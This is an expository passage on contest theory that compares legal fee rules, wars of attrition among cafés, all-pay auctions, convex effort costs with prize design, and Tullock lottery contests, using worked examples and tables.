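Klemperer reports that American seminar audiences usually find it natural to assume that the bigger spender wins, while audiences elsewhere often think it too cynical. He uses the assumption only as a benchmark. Baye and colleagues defend it for evenly matched disputes, such as a custody battle between two equally suitable parents, and argue that one-sided cases tend to settle or be dismissed early. But each side in their model wins half the time under every fee rule, so the model cannot explain the rise in plaintiffs' success rate in Florida.

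A more realistic model would let both spending and the merits affect the outcome. *An Experimental Analysis of the Structure of Legal Fees* does this and compares the American and English rules in the laboratory. Klemperer notes that his results extend "somewhat" to lawsuits in which the bigger spender wins with probability λ and the more deserving side wins otherwise.

Suppose that neither firm knows which side the merits favour, and that each is equally likely to be the deserving one. Spending then has only λ times its former effect on the chance of winning, and total spending under the American rule falls from 1/3 to λ/3. If the loser pays all of the winner's costs, a firm with value 0 loses with probability (1 + λ)/2 and then pays its rival's costs. The same steps as before give

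L = λ/6 + L(1 + λ)/2,

so total spending is 2λ/(3(1 − λ)). When spending decides half of all cases, the total is 1/6 under the American rule and 2/3 under the full loser-pays rule. When it decides nine cases in ten, the totals are 0.3 and 6, which means that the two firms would spend $600,000 on a patent worth at most $100,000.

Katz reports that Charles Plott found the same extremes in a different model. The fee rule does not affect spending if the parties' efforts have no influence on the outcome, but spending under the English rule grows without limit if those efforts entirely determine it. Actual loser-pays systems restrain spending by letting winners recover only what a judge considers reasonable. In the patent model, such a limit reduces the expected loss of a firm with value 0, and therefore also reduces the extra spending by every other type of firm.

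## A war of attrition that shrinks to two players

In a war of attrition, contestants pay for as long as they stay in, and they can watch one another leave. In the lobbying contest and the lawsuit, by contrast, each side chose its spending once, without seeing what the others spent. Suppose the city lets any firm open a café by the river, but only one café can make a profit there. Each café loses $10,000 a month while it has at least one rival. A café that closes stops losing money, and the last one open wins the market. The market's value to each firm is again private and spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. Effort here is time spent open, and since every month costs the same, total cost measures total effort.

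### Two cafés

With two cafés, the war ends as soon as one closes. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, works out how long each type holds out. A café compares the cost of staying open a little longer with the chance that its rival closes in that time. Cafés with lower values close earlier, so when a café of type v is about to close, a rival that is still open must have a value between v and 1 (where 1 stands for $100,000). A fraction d/(1 − v) of such rivals have values between v and v + d. The café will pay up to v·d/(1 − v) to outlast them, so the most it is prepared to lose in total is

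T(v) = ∫ x/(1 − x) dx = −ln(1 − v) − v, with x running from 0 to v.

A café with value 60 closes after losing $31,600, which takes just over three months. One with value 90 would hold out until it had lost $140,300, more than the market is worth to it, because it can't recover what it has already lost, and at each moment the chance that the rival is about to close justifies staying a little longer. The rival usually closes much earlier, so a café with value 90 loses $40,500 on average, the same amount it would spend on lobbying in the two-firm all-pay auction.

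This match follows from the payment identity, because the firm with the higher value wins in both contests and a firm with value 0 spends nothing. The total cost is therefore $33,300 on average. The two cafés together lose $20,000 a month, so the war lasts 1.7 months on average.

### Why only two cafés fight

Klemperer and Bulow (1999) found in *The Generalized War of Attrition* that when a single winner takes the market, all but the two firms with the highest values drop out instantly, even though each firm knows only its own value. Klemperer says many people had assumed that in a war among three or ten cafés, the weakest would close gradually.

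Klemperer derives this by applying revenue equivalence twice. Take three cafés:

1. At the start, the theorem says that expected total cost equals the expected second-highest value, as in the auctions compared earlier. For three uniform values this is 50.
2. Suppose that the weakest café has closed and two remain. What they have lost so far no longer affects their decisions, so they begin a new two-player war. The higher value will win it, and the lowest type that could still be open would close at once. The theorem applies again, and the expected cost from now on is the expected lower value of these two cafés.
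3. The lower value of the last two cafés is the second-highest of the original three, so this cost also averages 50.
4. The whole war costs 50 on average, and so does the part after the first closure. The cafés can't have spent anything before it, so the weakest must have closed immediately.

For example, if the weakest café has value 25, the other two have values spread evenly between 25 and 100, and the lower of the two averages 50. The argument works for any number of cafés.

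The conclusion cannot be literally true. A café with value 40 is the weakest of three 36 per cent of the time and the strongest 16 per cent of the time, and it cannot instantly learn its rank. The cafés also could not follow a rule that all those below some cut-off close at the start, because one just below it would do better to wait a moment in case all its rivals closed and left it the market. As Klemperer notes, the game has no symmetric equilibrium.

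He also explains, without using the theorem, why waiting isn't worthwhile against several rivals. If each rival has a 1 per cent chance of closing in the next day, a café with one rival has a 1 per cent chance of winning by staying open that day. With two rivals, both must close, so the chance is only 0.01 per cent. Halving the wait then halves its cost but cuts the chance of winning to a quarter. For a short enough wait, the cost exceeds the benefit, so a café that plans to close soon should close now. By the same reasoning, it should have closed earlier. With a single rival, the cost and the chance of winning shrink in proportion, so waiting can be worthwhile.

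### A small cost after quitting

Instant exit makes sense as the limit of behavior in games that do have a symmetric equilibrium. In Klemperer and Bulow's general model, a contestant that quits keeps paying a fraction c of the full cost until the war ends. For example, a café that has closed might still owe part of its rent.

When the weakest of three cafés is about to close, it has no real chance of winning, because both rivals would have to close in the next instant. It therefore only wants to minimise its losses. If it stays open until slightly higher types have been eliminated, it pays the full monthly rate. If it closes, it pays only c times that rate while the other two eliminate the same types. It is willing to close at the planned moment only if both options cost the same, so two cafés must take 1/c times as long as three to eliminate those types. Levin shows that each earlier stage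 is faster again by the same factor.

If c is 1 per cent, the weakest of three cafés closes after about six hours on average, and the other two then fight for two and a half months. As c falls to zero, the first stage becomes instantaneous. Klemperer mentions other games with the same limit. In one, cafés may close only at fixed dates, and the game approaches this limit as the dates move closer together.

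Total cost with three cafés is 50(1 + c). Levin works through c = 1/2, which gives 75. The extra 25 comes from the payoff of the lowest type, a café with value 0, which closes immediately but still expects to pay $8,300 while the others fight. Every other type's expected payment rises by the same amount, as in lawsuits where the loser pays part of the winner's costs.

A similar pattern appears when players know each other's values. *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (Helgesson and Wennberg, 2012) describes a 1989 model by John Haigh and Chris Cannings in which each player who leaves receives a larger prize than the one before. The average wait in each round is proportional to the gap between successive prizes, so it shrinks to zero as the early prizes become equal. *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information* (Wang, 2022) finds equilibria in which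 all surplus players but one exit immediately, if the players are about equally strong.

### Why more cafés make the war longer

In the limit where c is zero, total cost is $50,000 with three cafés and $81,800 with ten, although only two ever fight. The two finalists together lose $20,000 a month, so the war lasts 2.5 months on average with three cafés and 4.1 months with ten.

A third café raises the total by changing who the finalists are. One third of the time it has the lowest value of the three, closes at once and changes nothing. Otherwise it replaces the weaker of the original two, and in these cases the weaker finalist's average value rises from 25 to 50. An increase of 25 in two thirds of cases averages 16.7 overall, which accounts for the rise in the total from 33.3 to 50.

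With ten cafés, eight close at the start, and the highest value among those eight averages 73. Each of the two remaining cafés therefore knows that its rival values the market at least as much as any of the eight did. The range of possible values is now narrow, but the values are high, and the two cafés hold out longer.

Each type's expected payment is the same as in the all-pay auction, but the risk is different. Among ten firms in the all-pay auction, a firm with value 60 spends about $540 for certain. In the war of attrition, it has a 93 per cent chance of closing immediately and losing nothing, and a 7 per cent chance of reaching the final two, in which case it loses about $7,700 on average.

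Instant exit also requires that the cafés can see one another leave. If all three must fix their closing dates in advance, a café with value 60 plans to stay open for up to 1.9 months, and all three lose money. The remaining two can't change their dates when the first café closes, so the second step of Klemperer's argument fails. But the café with the highest value still wins and a café with value 0 still loses nothing, so the expected total is again 50.

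### When quitters pay in full

In the opposite case, c = 1, a player who quits keeps incurring the same costs until the war is over. Klemperer and Bulow apply this to firms that each want the industry to adopt their own technical standard and lose money until only one standard is left. Levin's example is a faculty meeting that nobody may leave until enough professors have volunteered for a committee. Agastya and McAfee (2006) point out in *Continuing Wars of Attrition* that c = 0 and c = 1 are identical with two firms, because the first exit ends the war.

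When c = 1, the factor 1/c is also 1, so the pace doesn't change when a firm gives up. Even with more than two firms, each firm follows the same plan T(v) as in a two-firm war, whatever its rivals do. A firm with value 60 gives up after 3.2 months whether it began with one rival or nine. The war lasts until the firm with the second-highest value gives up, and all the firms pay until then, including those that gave up earlier.

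| | 2 firms | 3 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitters stop paying: total cost ($ thousand) | 33.3 | 50.0 | 81.8 |
| Quitters stop paying: duration (months) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Quitters pay in full: total cost ($ thousand) | 33.3 | 100.0 | 1,110.8 |
| Quitters pay in full: duration (months) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 11.1 |

Ten firms together spend an average of more than $1.1 million to settle a contest whose prize is worth at most $100,000 to any of them. Even a firm with the highest possible value expects to end up about $93,000 worse off. Any of these firms would gain by staying out of the industry, so the model suits only disputes that the participants can't escape.

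### Unequal rivals and other equilibria

All these totals assume that cafés with the same value close at the same time. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that even two players with uniformly distributed values have a continuum of other equilibria. In one of them, the first café holds out as long with a value of 50 as the second does with a value of 66.7, so the first sometimes wins even though the second values the market more. This changes the allocation rule, and total cost falls from 33.3 to 31.8.

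Theorists often choose among these equilibria by adding a small chance that a player never quits. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero prove that this leaves a single equilibrium only if values have an upper limit, as they do here. But the outcome can be very sensitive to differences between the players. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, finds that if two players differ even slightly in perceived strength, the one who seems weaker soon concedes. His main model has a deadline, and as it goes to infinity, the concession becomes instantaneous and total cost falls to zero, even though two players still want the prize.

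### When values are related

The war of attrition and the all-pay auction also stop raising the same total when the contestants' values are related. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, study the version in which contestants fix their quitting times in advance. They assume that a high value for one contestant makes high values for the others more likely. If this relationship is not too strong, the war of attrition raises at least as much as the all-pay auction, for any number of contestants. Revenue equivalence fails here because the values are not independent, even though the highest type still wins and the lowest still pays nothing.

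In one of their examples, two contestants have values x and y between 0 and 1, with joint density proportional to 1 + xy. The expected total effort is 0.380 in the all-pay auction and 0.390 in the war of attrition, compared with expected revenue of 0.373 in a second-price auction.

The difference comes from what a contestant would pay if it copied a lower type. Suppose a café with value 90 plans to close when a café with value 60 would. If values are independent, it expects to pay the same as the café with value 60. If values are related, it probably faces a stronger rival than that café would, so the war is likely to last longer and cost it more. This makes copying less attractive, and high types keep less of what they win. In the all-pay auction, the café would exert the lower type's effort whatever its rival's value, so copying carries no extra penalty. Myerson's side bets also penalise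 copying, by making payments depend on the rival's type.

Krishna and Morgan also find that an all-pay auction raises at least as much as a first-price auction, but in the blockchain simulations by Adadurov and colleagues it raised much less once values shared a common factor. The results may differ because of how strongly the contestants' values are related. Krishna and Morgan's ranking requires contestants with higher values to bid more, and they cite an example by Robert Weber in which they don't. Two contestants' values are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 1 and 2. A contestant with a value just below 1 almost surely has the higher value and bids a lot, but one with a value just above 1 almost surely has the lower value and bids almost nothing, because it would have to pay even if it lost.

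## Equal rivals with known values, and effort that grows costlier

In all the contests so far, each firm alone knew what the prize was worth to it. Suppose now that the café licence is worth $100,000 to every firm, and they all know this. They lobby as before, and the one that spends the most wins. Expected total spending is then $100,000, whether two, three or ten firms compete.

### Why the firms randomise

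In a symmetric equilibrium of this contest, each firm chooses its spending at random. If all the firms spent the same fixed amount below $100,000, any of them could win for certain by adding a dollar. If they all spent $100,000, each would lose money on average and would do better to spend nothing. No single amount can have a positive probability either, because rivals would then gain by spending slightly more.

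Write V for the value of the licence and F(x) for the probability that a firm spends less than x. A firm that spends the lowest amount in the range always loses, since ties never happen. That amount must therefore be zero, and so must the payoff from spending it. A firm will randomise only among amounts that pay equally well, so every amount in the range has an expected payoff of zero:

V·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ − x = 0, which gives F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n − 1)).

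With two firms, each is equally likely to spend any amount from $0 to $100,000. With three, a firm spends less than $25,000 half the time. With ten, it spends less than $200 half the time but has a 7 per cent chance of spending more than $50,000.

By symmetry each firm wins with probability 1/n. Since its expected payoff is zero, it must spend V/n on average, and the n firms together spend V. This is full dissipation, which occurs even with two contestants, but only on average. Half the time, two firms together spend more than the licence is worth.

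Total cost always equals the prize's value to the winner minus the firms' combined gain. When values are private and uniformly distributed, adding firms raises the winner's value and lowers the combined gain. When values are equal and known, the prize is worth V to any winner, and competition between two firms is enough to reduce the combined gain to zero. Adding a third firm changes the allocation rule, so revenue equivalence doesn't apply, but total cost stays the same because the prize is still worth V to the winner and the combined gain is still zero.

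Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, show that contests with three or more equal contestants have a continuum of asymmetric equilibria as well as the symmetric one. With three firms, two randomise over the whole range from 0 to V. The third either spends nothing or randomises above some threshold b, which can be anywhere in the range. If b is $25,000, the third firm spends nothing half the time. On average, it spends $29,200 and the other two spend $35,400 each, again totalling $100,000. If b is $100,000, the third firm never spends anything, and the other two behave as if it weren't there.

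The third firm wins less often in these equilibria than in the symmetric one, but every firm's expected payoff is still zero, so the total is still V. But Baye and colleagues find that the total varies from one equilibrium to another when one contestant values the prize more than several equal rivals do.

### Between known and private values

Baranski and Goel's model, which has finitely many types, connects this contest to the one with private values. With only one type, it is the known-value contest, and that type randomises over the whole range. As the types get closer together, the model approaches the continuous one.

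In an intermediate case, each firm values the licence at either 40 or 60 (thousand dollars), with equal chances, and only that firm knows its value. With two firms, one with the lower value spends a random amount between 0 and 20, and one with the higher value spends a random amount between 20 and 50. These amounts average 10 and 35, so the two firms together spend 45 on average.

In all these cases, expected total effort in the symmetric equilibrium equals the expected second-highest value. The table compares three contests in which the average value is 50:

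| Value of the licence ($ thousand) | Total, 2 firms | Total, 3 firms | Total, 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for every firm, known to all | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 40 or 60, private | 45.0 | 50.0 | 59.8 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100, private | 33.3 | 50.0 | 81.8 |

As more firms join, the second-highest value stays the same if all values are equal but rises if they differ, and it rises more when they are further apart. If private values are spread evenly between 49 and 51, going from two firms to ten raises the total only from 49.7 to 50.6. The totals are equal at three firms only because these distributions are symmetric, so the middle of three values averages 50.

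Individual efforts still vary widely when the range of values is that narrow. A firm whose value is higher than a fraction q of the possible values spends about 50·qⁿ⁻¹. Since q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, these efforts have almost the same distribution as the random efforts in the known-value contest. An observer who couldn't see the small differences in value would think the firms were choosing at random.

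### Cost and effort

So far, total effort has equalled total cost, because a dollar of lobbying costs a dollar. Now suppose the city gives the licence to the firm that restores the longest stretch of riverbank. Each firm does the easy parts first, so every further metre costs more than the last. The city cares about effort, which is the length restored, while the firms care about what it costs them.

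The firm that restores the most also bears the highest cost, so ranking the firms by effort is the same as ranking them by cost. The equilibrium distribution of costs therefore doesn't depend on the cost function, as Ryvkin and Wu (2026) point out in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*. We can find the costs first and then convert each one into effort.

For the conversion, write a firm's random cost as V·qⁿ⁻¹, where q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If cost is effort squared, effort is the square root of this amount. It averages 2√V/(n + 1) per firm, so total effort is

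(2n/(n + 1))·√V.

If cost is instead the square root of effort, each further unit of effort is cheaper than the last. Effort is then the square of cost and averages V²/(2n − 1) per firm, so total effort is

(n/(2n − 1))·V².

For a prize worth 1, the figures are:

| | 2 contestants | 3 contestants | 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, for any cost function | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cost = effort squared: total effort | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 |
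| Cost = effort squared: effort per contestant | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Cost = square root of effort: total effort | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Cost = square root of effort: effort per contestant | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Total effort changes with the number of contestants because the same total cost, V, is divided differently. With two contestants, a quarter of the total comes from contestants who each spend less than half the value of the prize. This share rises to 35 per cent with three contestants and 46 per cent with ten. Under any convex cost function (one where each unit of effort costs more than the last), a dollar buys more effort from someone who has spent little than from someone who has already spent a lot. As contestants join, more of the money comes in small amounts, so the same total cost buys more effort. Under any concave cost function, where each unit costs less than the last,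 small amounts buy less effort per dollar, so total effort falls as contestants join.

The asymmetric equilibria with three contestants also differ in total effort, even though they all have the same total cost. If cost is effort squared, total effort is 1.33 when only two of the three are active, 1.46 when the third stays out half the time, and 1.50 in the symmetric equilibrium.

### Effort per contestant

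*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) concludes that adding contestants always discourages effort when costs are convex. This result concerns the effort of each contestant, so it is consistent with the rising totals in the table. A seminar abstract for the same work (Strack, 2017, *Turning up the heat*) describes effort as lower "on average". In the table, effort per contestant falls from 0.67 to 0.18 as the number of contestants goes from two to ten, while total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.82. Extra contestants are therefore a concern for a manager who wants each employee to work hard, but they help a city that wants as much riverbank restored as possible.

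When there is only one prize, the fall in individual effort doesn't depend on convex costs either. Each firm's cost is V·qⁿ⁻¹, which falls as n rises for every q below 1, so individual effort falls under any cost function.

Convexity does matter for two other changes that Fang and colleagues study. They find that when costs are convex, effort falls if the prizes become more unequal or the contest is scaled up. Scaling up means multiplying the numbers of contestants and prizes by the same factor, for example by merging two contests, each between two people for one prize, into one contest between four people for two prizes. Neither change alters the total number of people, so individual and total effort move in the same direction.

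Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, explain why unequal prizes have this effect. Contestants expect a payoff of zero in the symmetric equilibrium, so each one's expected cost equals an equal share of the prize money, however the organiser divides it. More unequal prizes make very high efforts more rewarding and moderate efforts less so, and contestants respond by spreading their efforts more widely. If costs are convex, a wider spread around the same average effort would raise the expected cost, so average effort has to fall to keep that cost unchanged. If costs are concave, average effort rises.

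Suppose four contestants compete for prize money of 2, and cost is effort squared. Total cost is 2 under all of the following arrangements, but total effort differs:

| Arrangement | Total effort |
|---|---|
| One contest with a single prize of 2 | 2.26 |
| One contest with two prizes of 1 | 2.56 |
| Two separate two-person contests, each with a prize of 1 | 2.67 |
| One contest with three prizes of 2/3 | 2.75 |

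Merging the two small contests while keeping their prizes lowers total effort by about 4 per cent. Fang and colleagues accordingly advise firms that promotion contests within each division can get more effort from employees than a single contest across the whole firm. But if the organiser can also change the prizes, the best arrangement in the table is one large contest in which everyone except the last-placed contestant gets the same prize.

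Ryvkin and Wu show that an organiser who knows only that costs are convex and that contestants meet some minimum level of productivity can still guarantee the most effort by giving equal prizes to everyone but the last. They also allow for loss aversion, which means that doing worse than expected hurts contestants more than doing better pleases them. If loss aversion is moderate, the last-placed contestant should get nothing. If it is strong, some people would rather stay away than risk disappointment, and the organiser should give a small prize for last place. The best set of prizes still leaves some people out, because a last prize large enough to bring everyone in would leave too little difference between the prizes.

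These results also assume that effort alone decides the ranking. Kim and colleagues let each contestant add a fair gamble to their output, as a researcher does by choosing a method that might fail or produce a breakthrough. With convex costs, contestants then gamble on output instead of randomising their effort. With n contestants, each chooses the effort x at which x times the marginal cost of effort equals 1/n of the prize money. If cost is effort squared and the prize money is 1, each contestant bears a cost of 1/(2n). Total cost is still the same for any number of contestants, but it is now 1/2, so the contestants keep half of the prize money. Total effort is √(n/2), which rises from 1.00 with two contestants to 2.24 with ten. How the organiser divides the money no longer affects effort.

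### Merging contests when values are private

Merging contests can raise total effort when values are private. Suppose four firms lobby for two identical café licences, and each can win at most one. Their values are private and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each unit of effort costs one unit. If the city pairs the firms at random and holds a separate contest for each licence, each contest draws 1/3 in effort on average, for a total of 2/3. If it instead holds one contest and gives the licences to the two highest spenders, the average total is 4/5. If every firm were known to value a licence at V, the total would average 2V under both arrangements.

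The merger raises the total because it changes who wins. In one third of cases, random pairing puts the two firms with the highest values in the same contest, so the second-highest loses and the third-highest wins the other licence. In a single contest, the two highest always win. In those cases, the merger therefore raises the value of the second licence's winner from 2/5 to 3/5 on average, and its marginal value, 2v − 1, by 2/5. Averaged over all cases, the gain is 2/15, which takes the total from 2/3 to 4/5. When values are equal and known, the merger doesn't produce this gain because it makes no difference which firm wins.

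A firm of type v spends v²/2 in a two-person contest and 2v³ − 3v⁴/2 in the merged one. Types below 1/3 therefore spend less in the merged contest, and types above 1/3 spend more, except the highest type, which spends the same in both. Andreoni and Brownback, in *Grading on a Curve and Other Effects of Group Size*, found this pattern in a laboratory experiment. Low-skilled students exerted less effort in auctions with 20 bidders and ten prizes than in auctions with two bidders and one prize, and high-skilled students exerted more.

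If the firms restore riverbank and cost is effort squared, a merger raises total cost by giving the licences to firms that value them more. But it also concentrates that cost on fewer firms, which makes each unit of effort more expensive. The first effect is larger in this example, so total effort rises from 1.41 to 1.52. If the four firms had equal known values, the same merger would reduce total effort.

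### When revenue equivalence becomes payoff equivalence

Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, uses "payoff equivalence" to mean the part of revenue equivalence that still holds when effort costs are convex. The payment identity determines each type's expected cost, but expected effort also depends on how that cost varies around its average.

For example, suppose two firms with private values spread evenly from 0 to 1 compete for one licence. The city could require both to restore riverbank before it chooses the winner, or it could ask each to promise a length and make only the winner do the work. Under both rules, the firm with the higher value wins and a firm with value 0 has a payoff of zero, so a firm with value 0.6 has the same expected cost, 0.18. If both firms do the work, this firm always bears that cost, and its effort is 0.42. If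 only the winner works, the firm bears a cost of 0.30 with probability 0.6. Its effort is then 0.55 when it wins and 0.33 on average. Averaged over all possible values, total cost is 1/3 under both rules, but total effort is 0.71 when both firms work and 0.57 when only the winner does.

Zhang proves that this ranking holds generally. For any allocation rule that an organiser can implement, no arrangement gets more effort than one in which each type's effort is the same whether it wins or loses, because varying a contestant's effort wastes cost when costs are convex. In the all-pay contest, the effort of type v is

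a(v) = c⁻¹( v·P(v) − ∫ P(x) dx ), with x running from 0 to v,

where c is the cost function and c⁻¹ converts cost back into effort. The expression in brackets is the payment identity with the lowest type's payoff set to zero. If effort costs one unit per unit, the formula gives the same total effort as Myerson's.

The formula shows how total effort changes with the number of contestants. With cost equal to effort squared, uniform private values and a single prize worth 1, total effort is

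2√(n(n − 1))/(n + 2),

which is 0.71 with two contestants, 0.98 with three and 1.58 with ten. Zhang's general result is that an organiser who can choose the prizes freely, within a fixed budget, does best with a single contest and as many contestants as possible. Zhang attributes earlier findings in favour of smaller or separate contests, including those of Fang and colleagues, mainly to organisers who could not adjust the prizes in the best way.

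The prizes that produce the most total effort depend on the number of contestants. In the example with squared effort, a single prize is best for up to four contestants. With five or more, the strongest types would work so hard for a single prize that their last units of effort would be very costly, so the organiser gets more total effort by sometimes dividing the money among several high-ranked contestants. By contrast, when contestants have equal known values and convex costs, a single prize produces the least effort in any contest with three or more of them. When abilities are private, a large top prize also encourages the contestants who value it most, and in a small contest this can outweigh the extra cost of concentrating effort among them.

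## A lottery in which effort buys tickets

In an all-pay auction, a firm that outspends its rivals by a dollar is certain to win. Suppose the city instead holds a draw for the café licence and gives each firm one ticket for every dollar it spends on lobbying. A firm's chance of winning is then its share of total spending. Gordon Tullock proposed this contest in 1980 with court trials and other two-party conflicts in mind. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) describes it as the standard model of lobbying, research races and elections. As before, every firm values the licence at V = $100,000, and they all know this.

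### How much the firms spend

If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected payoff is

V·x/(x + Y) − x.

The firm spends up to the point where one more dollar adds exactly a dollar's worth of winning chances:

V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

When all n firms spend the same amount, Y = (n − 1)x. Each firm's effort is therefore ((n − 1)/n²)·V, and total effort is

((n − 1)/n)·V.

Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, prove that this is the only equilibrium without randomised efforts. In thousands of dollars, the figures are:

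| | 2 firms | 3 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per firm | 25.0 | 22.2 | 9.0 |
| Total effort | 50.0 | 66.7 | 90.0 |
| Expected payoff per firm | 25.0 | 11.1 | 1.0 |
| Total effort in the all-pay auction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The total stays below V because each extra ticket a firm buys also dilutes the tickets it already holds. If a firm has a share p of all tickets and total spending is X, one more dollar raises its chance of winning by (1 − p)/X. Setting the expected gain, V(1 − p)/X, equal to the dollar spent gives X = V(1 − p). Total effort is therefore below V by a fraction p, which is a half with two firms and a tenth with ten.

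The same condition applies when values differ but everyone knows them. A firm that values the licence at v holds a share 1 − X/v of the tickets, or none if X is at least v. Suppose two firms with value 100 are spending 50 in total. A third firm stays out if its value is 40, but if its value is 60 it joins and spends about 5, which raises the total to about 54.5. Five firms with value 100 spend 80 in total, so no firm with a value of 80 or less will join them.

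Cornes and Hartley show that m active contestants together spend at most a fraction (m − 1)/m of the prize, and spend that much only if they are identical. As more identical contestants join, their total spending approaches the value of the prize, V. People usually seem to spend less than this in such contests, a mismatch that John Riley named the "Tullock paradox".

### Equal odds and unequal totals

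With two firms, each has an even chance of winning in both the lottery and the all-pay auction, but total effort is 50 in the lottery and 100 in the all-pay auction. Revenue equivalence does not require equal totals just because the contestants and their odds are the same.

Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Monopoly to Competition* that in any symmetric equilibrium where someone always gets the prize, each of n contestants wins it with probability 1/n. These equal odds alone do not determine total effort, which is V minus the sum of the contestants' expected payoffs. Each contestant's expected payoff is 25 in the two-firm lottery and zero in the all-pay auction.

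The payment identity would normally determine how much contestants keep, because under it a contestant's payoff rises with its value at a rate equal to its probability of winning. This assumes that rivals behave the same way whatever the contestant's value is, which holds when they can't observe that value. If values are known, rivals respond to them and the assumption fails.

For example, suppose one firm's value stays at 100 while the other's, v, rises from 0 to 100. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for lottery efforts with unequal known values. The formula implies that the second firm wins with probability v/(v + 100). If the second firm's payoff rose at that rate per unit of v, it would reach 30.7 when v is 100. It reaches only 25, because the first firm raises its spending from 0 to 25 as v rises.

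In the all-pay auction, the second firm's win probability is v/200. Adding up those probabilities again gives a payoff of 25, but the firm's actual payoff stays at zero because its rival's extra spending cancels the whole gain. The identity therefore gives the wrong effort in both contests.

### The lottery with private values

When values are private, the identity applies to the lottery too. Suppose values are spread evenly between 99 and 101. In the all-pay auction, a firm's chance of winning rises from zero at value 99 to 100 per cent at value 101. In the lottery, where each firm spends about a quarter of its value, the chance rises only from 49.7 to 50.3 per cent. Averaged over types, a firm wins half the time in both contests, but revenue equivalence does not apply because it requires every type to have the same chance of winning in both.

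The highest type's payoff exceeds the lowest type's by 1 in both contests, as the identity requires. Payoffs range from 0 to 1 in the all-pay auction and from 24.5 to 25.5 in the lottery. They are higher in the lottery because even the lowest type can win, and its expected payoff is about a quarter of the licence's value. Total effort is 99.7 in the all-pay auction and about 50 in the lottery.

If values run from 0 to 100, the lowest type's payoff is zero in both contests, so only the allocation rules differ. The lottery is then hard to solve. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) reports that no formula for equilibrium effort is known even with identical contestants, and calculates efforts numerically. Ewerhart found a solution for one family of distributions, though, in *Rent-seeking contests with independent private values*.

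One can still put a limit on total effort. With two firms, the condition for the best effort of type v can be written as

x(v) = v · (average of p(1 − p)),

where p is the firm's chance of winning against each possible rival. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, no firm spends more than a quarter of its value, and total effort cannot exceed 25. Solving the condition numerically for evenly spread values gives a total of about 20, compared with 33.3 in the all-pay auction. A firm with value 90 wins about two thirds of the time instead of nine times in ten, and one with value 10 wins about a fifth of the time instead of a tenth. The winner's value averages about 60 instead of 66.7, so its marginal value, 2v − 100, averages about 20, which again equals total effort.

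Types near the middle of the range tend to spend the largest share of their value, because the product p(1 − p) in the formula is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. In Ewerhart's family of distributions, the median type spends the largest share.

Private information itself lowers effort here, since two firms known to value the licence at 50 would together spend 25. In a related two-player model, Sorokin and Matros find that private information lowers effort if extra effort by the player who is ahead makes the other's effort less productive, as it always does in a lottery. If the leader's extra effort makes the other's more productive, as when research findings leak to a competitor, private information raises effort.

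Other comparisons between lotteries and auctions depend on what the contestants value and know:

- When bidders care about the money a charity raises, Goeree, Maasland and colleagues (2005), in *How (not) to raise money*, find that all-pay auctions raise more than lotteries.
- When two players each have private information about a prize worth the same to both, Matros and Possajennikov (2016), in *Tullock Contests May Be Revenue Superior to Auctions in a Symmetric Setting*, show that a lottery can raise more than the standard auctions.
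- When private values are independent, Polishchuk and Tonis (2011), in *Endogenous contest success functions*, prove that an organiser can always get the greatest possible revenue from some contest of the kind Tullock proposed, if it can choose how effort affects the odds.

### Making effort count for more

The usual way to change how effort affects the odds is to raise each effort to a power r before calculating the shares. If firm i spends xᵢ, it wins with probability

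xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + … + xₙʳ).

When the exponent r is 1, the contest is an ordinary lottery. When r is 2, a firm that spends twice as much as its only rival is four times as likely to win. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction.

For known and equal values, the same steps as before give an effort of r((n − 1)/n²)·V per firm and a total of

r((n − 1)/n)·V.

Each firm wins V/n on average, so it breaks even when r = n/(n − 1). With a higher exponent, firms following the formula would each spend more than they expect to win, and each would do better to spend nothing. The formula therefore holds only up to r = n/(n − 1), where total effort is V.

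| Exponent | Total, 2 firms | Total, 3 firms | Total, 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 45.0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 90.0 |
| n/(n − 1) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When the exponent is fixed, total effort depends on the number of firms. An organiser can remove that dependence by adjusting the exponent. If it is 2 for two firms, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten, total effort is V each time. Every contest in the table gives each firm a 1/n chance of winning, even though total effort varies widely.

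Kawamori (2020), in *Extractive Contest Design*, traces the exponent n/(n − 1) to Robert Michaels's 1988 work and shows that with three or more contestants it doesn't guarantee a total effort of V. With three firms and an exponent of 1.5, there is one equilibrium in which each firm spends 33.3, for a total of 100, and another in which two firms spend 37.5 each and the third stays out, for a total of 75. With ten firms and the corresponding exponent, the total is still 98.8 when one firm stays out.

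An exponent of 2 avoids this problem. Kawamori proves that in every equilibrium without randomisation, exactly two firms spend V/2 each and the others spend nothing. The organiser then gets V without knowing V or how many firms will compete. Kawamori leaves open whether equilibria with randomised efforts could yield less.

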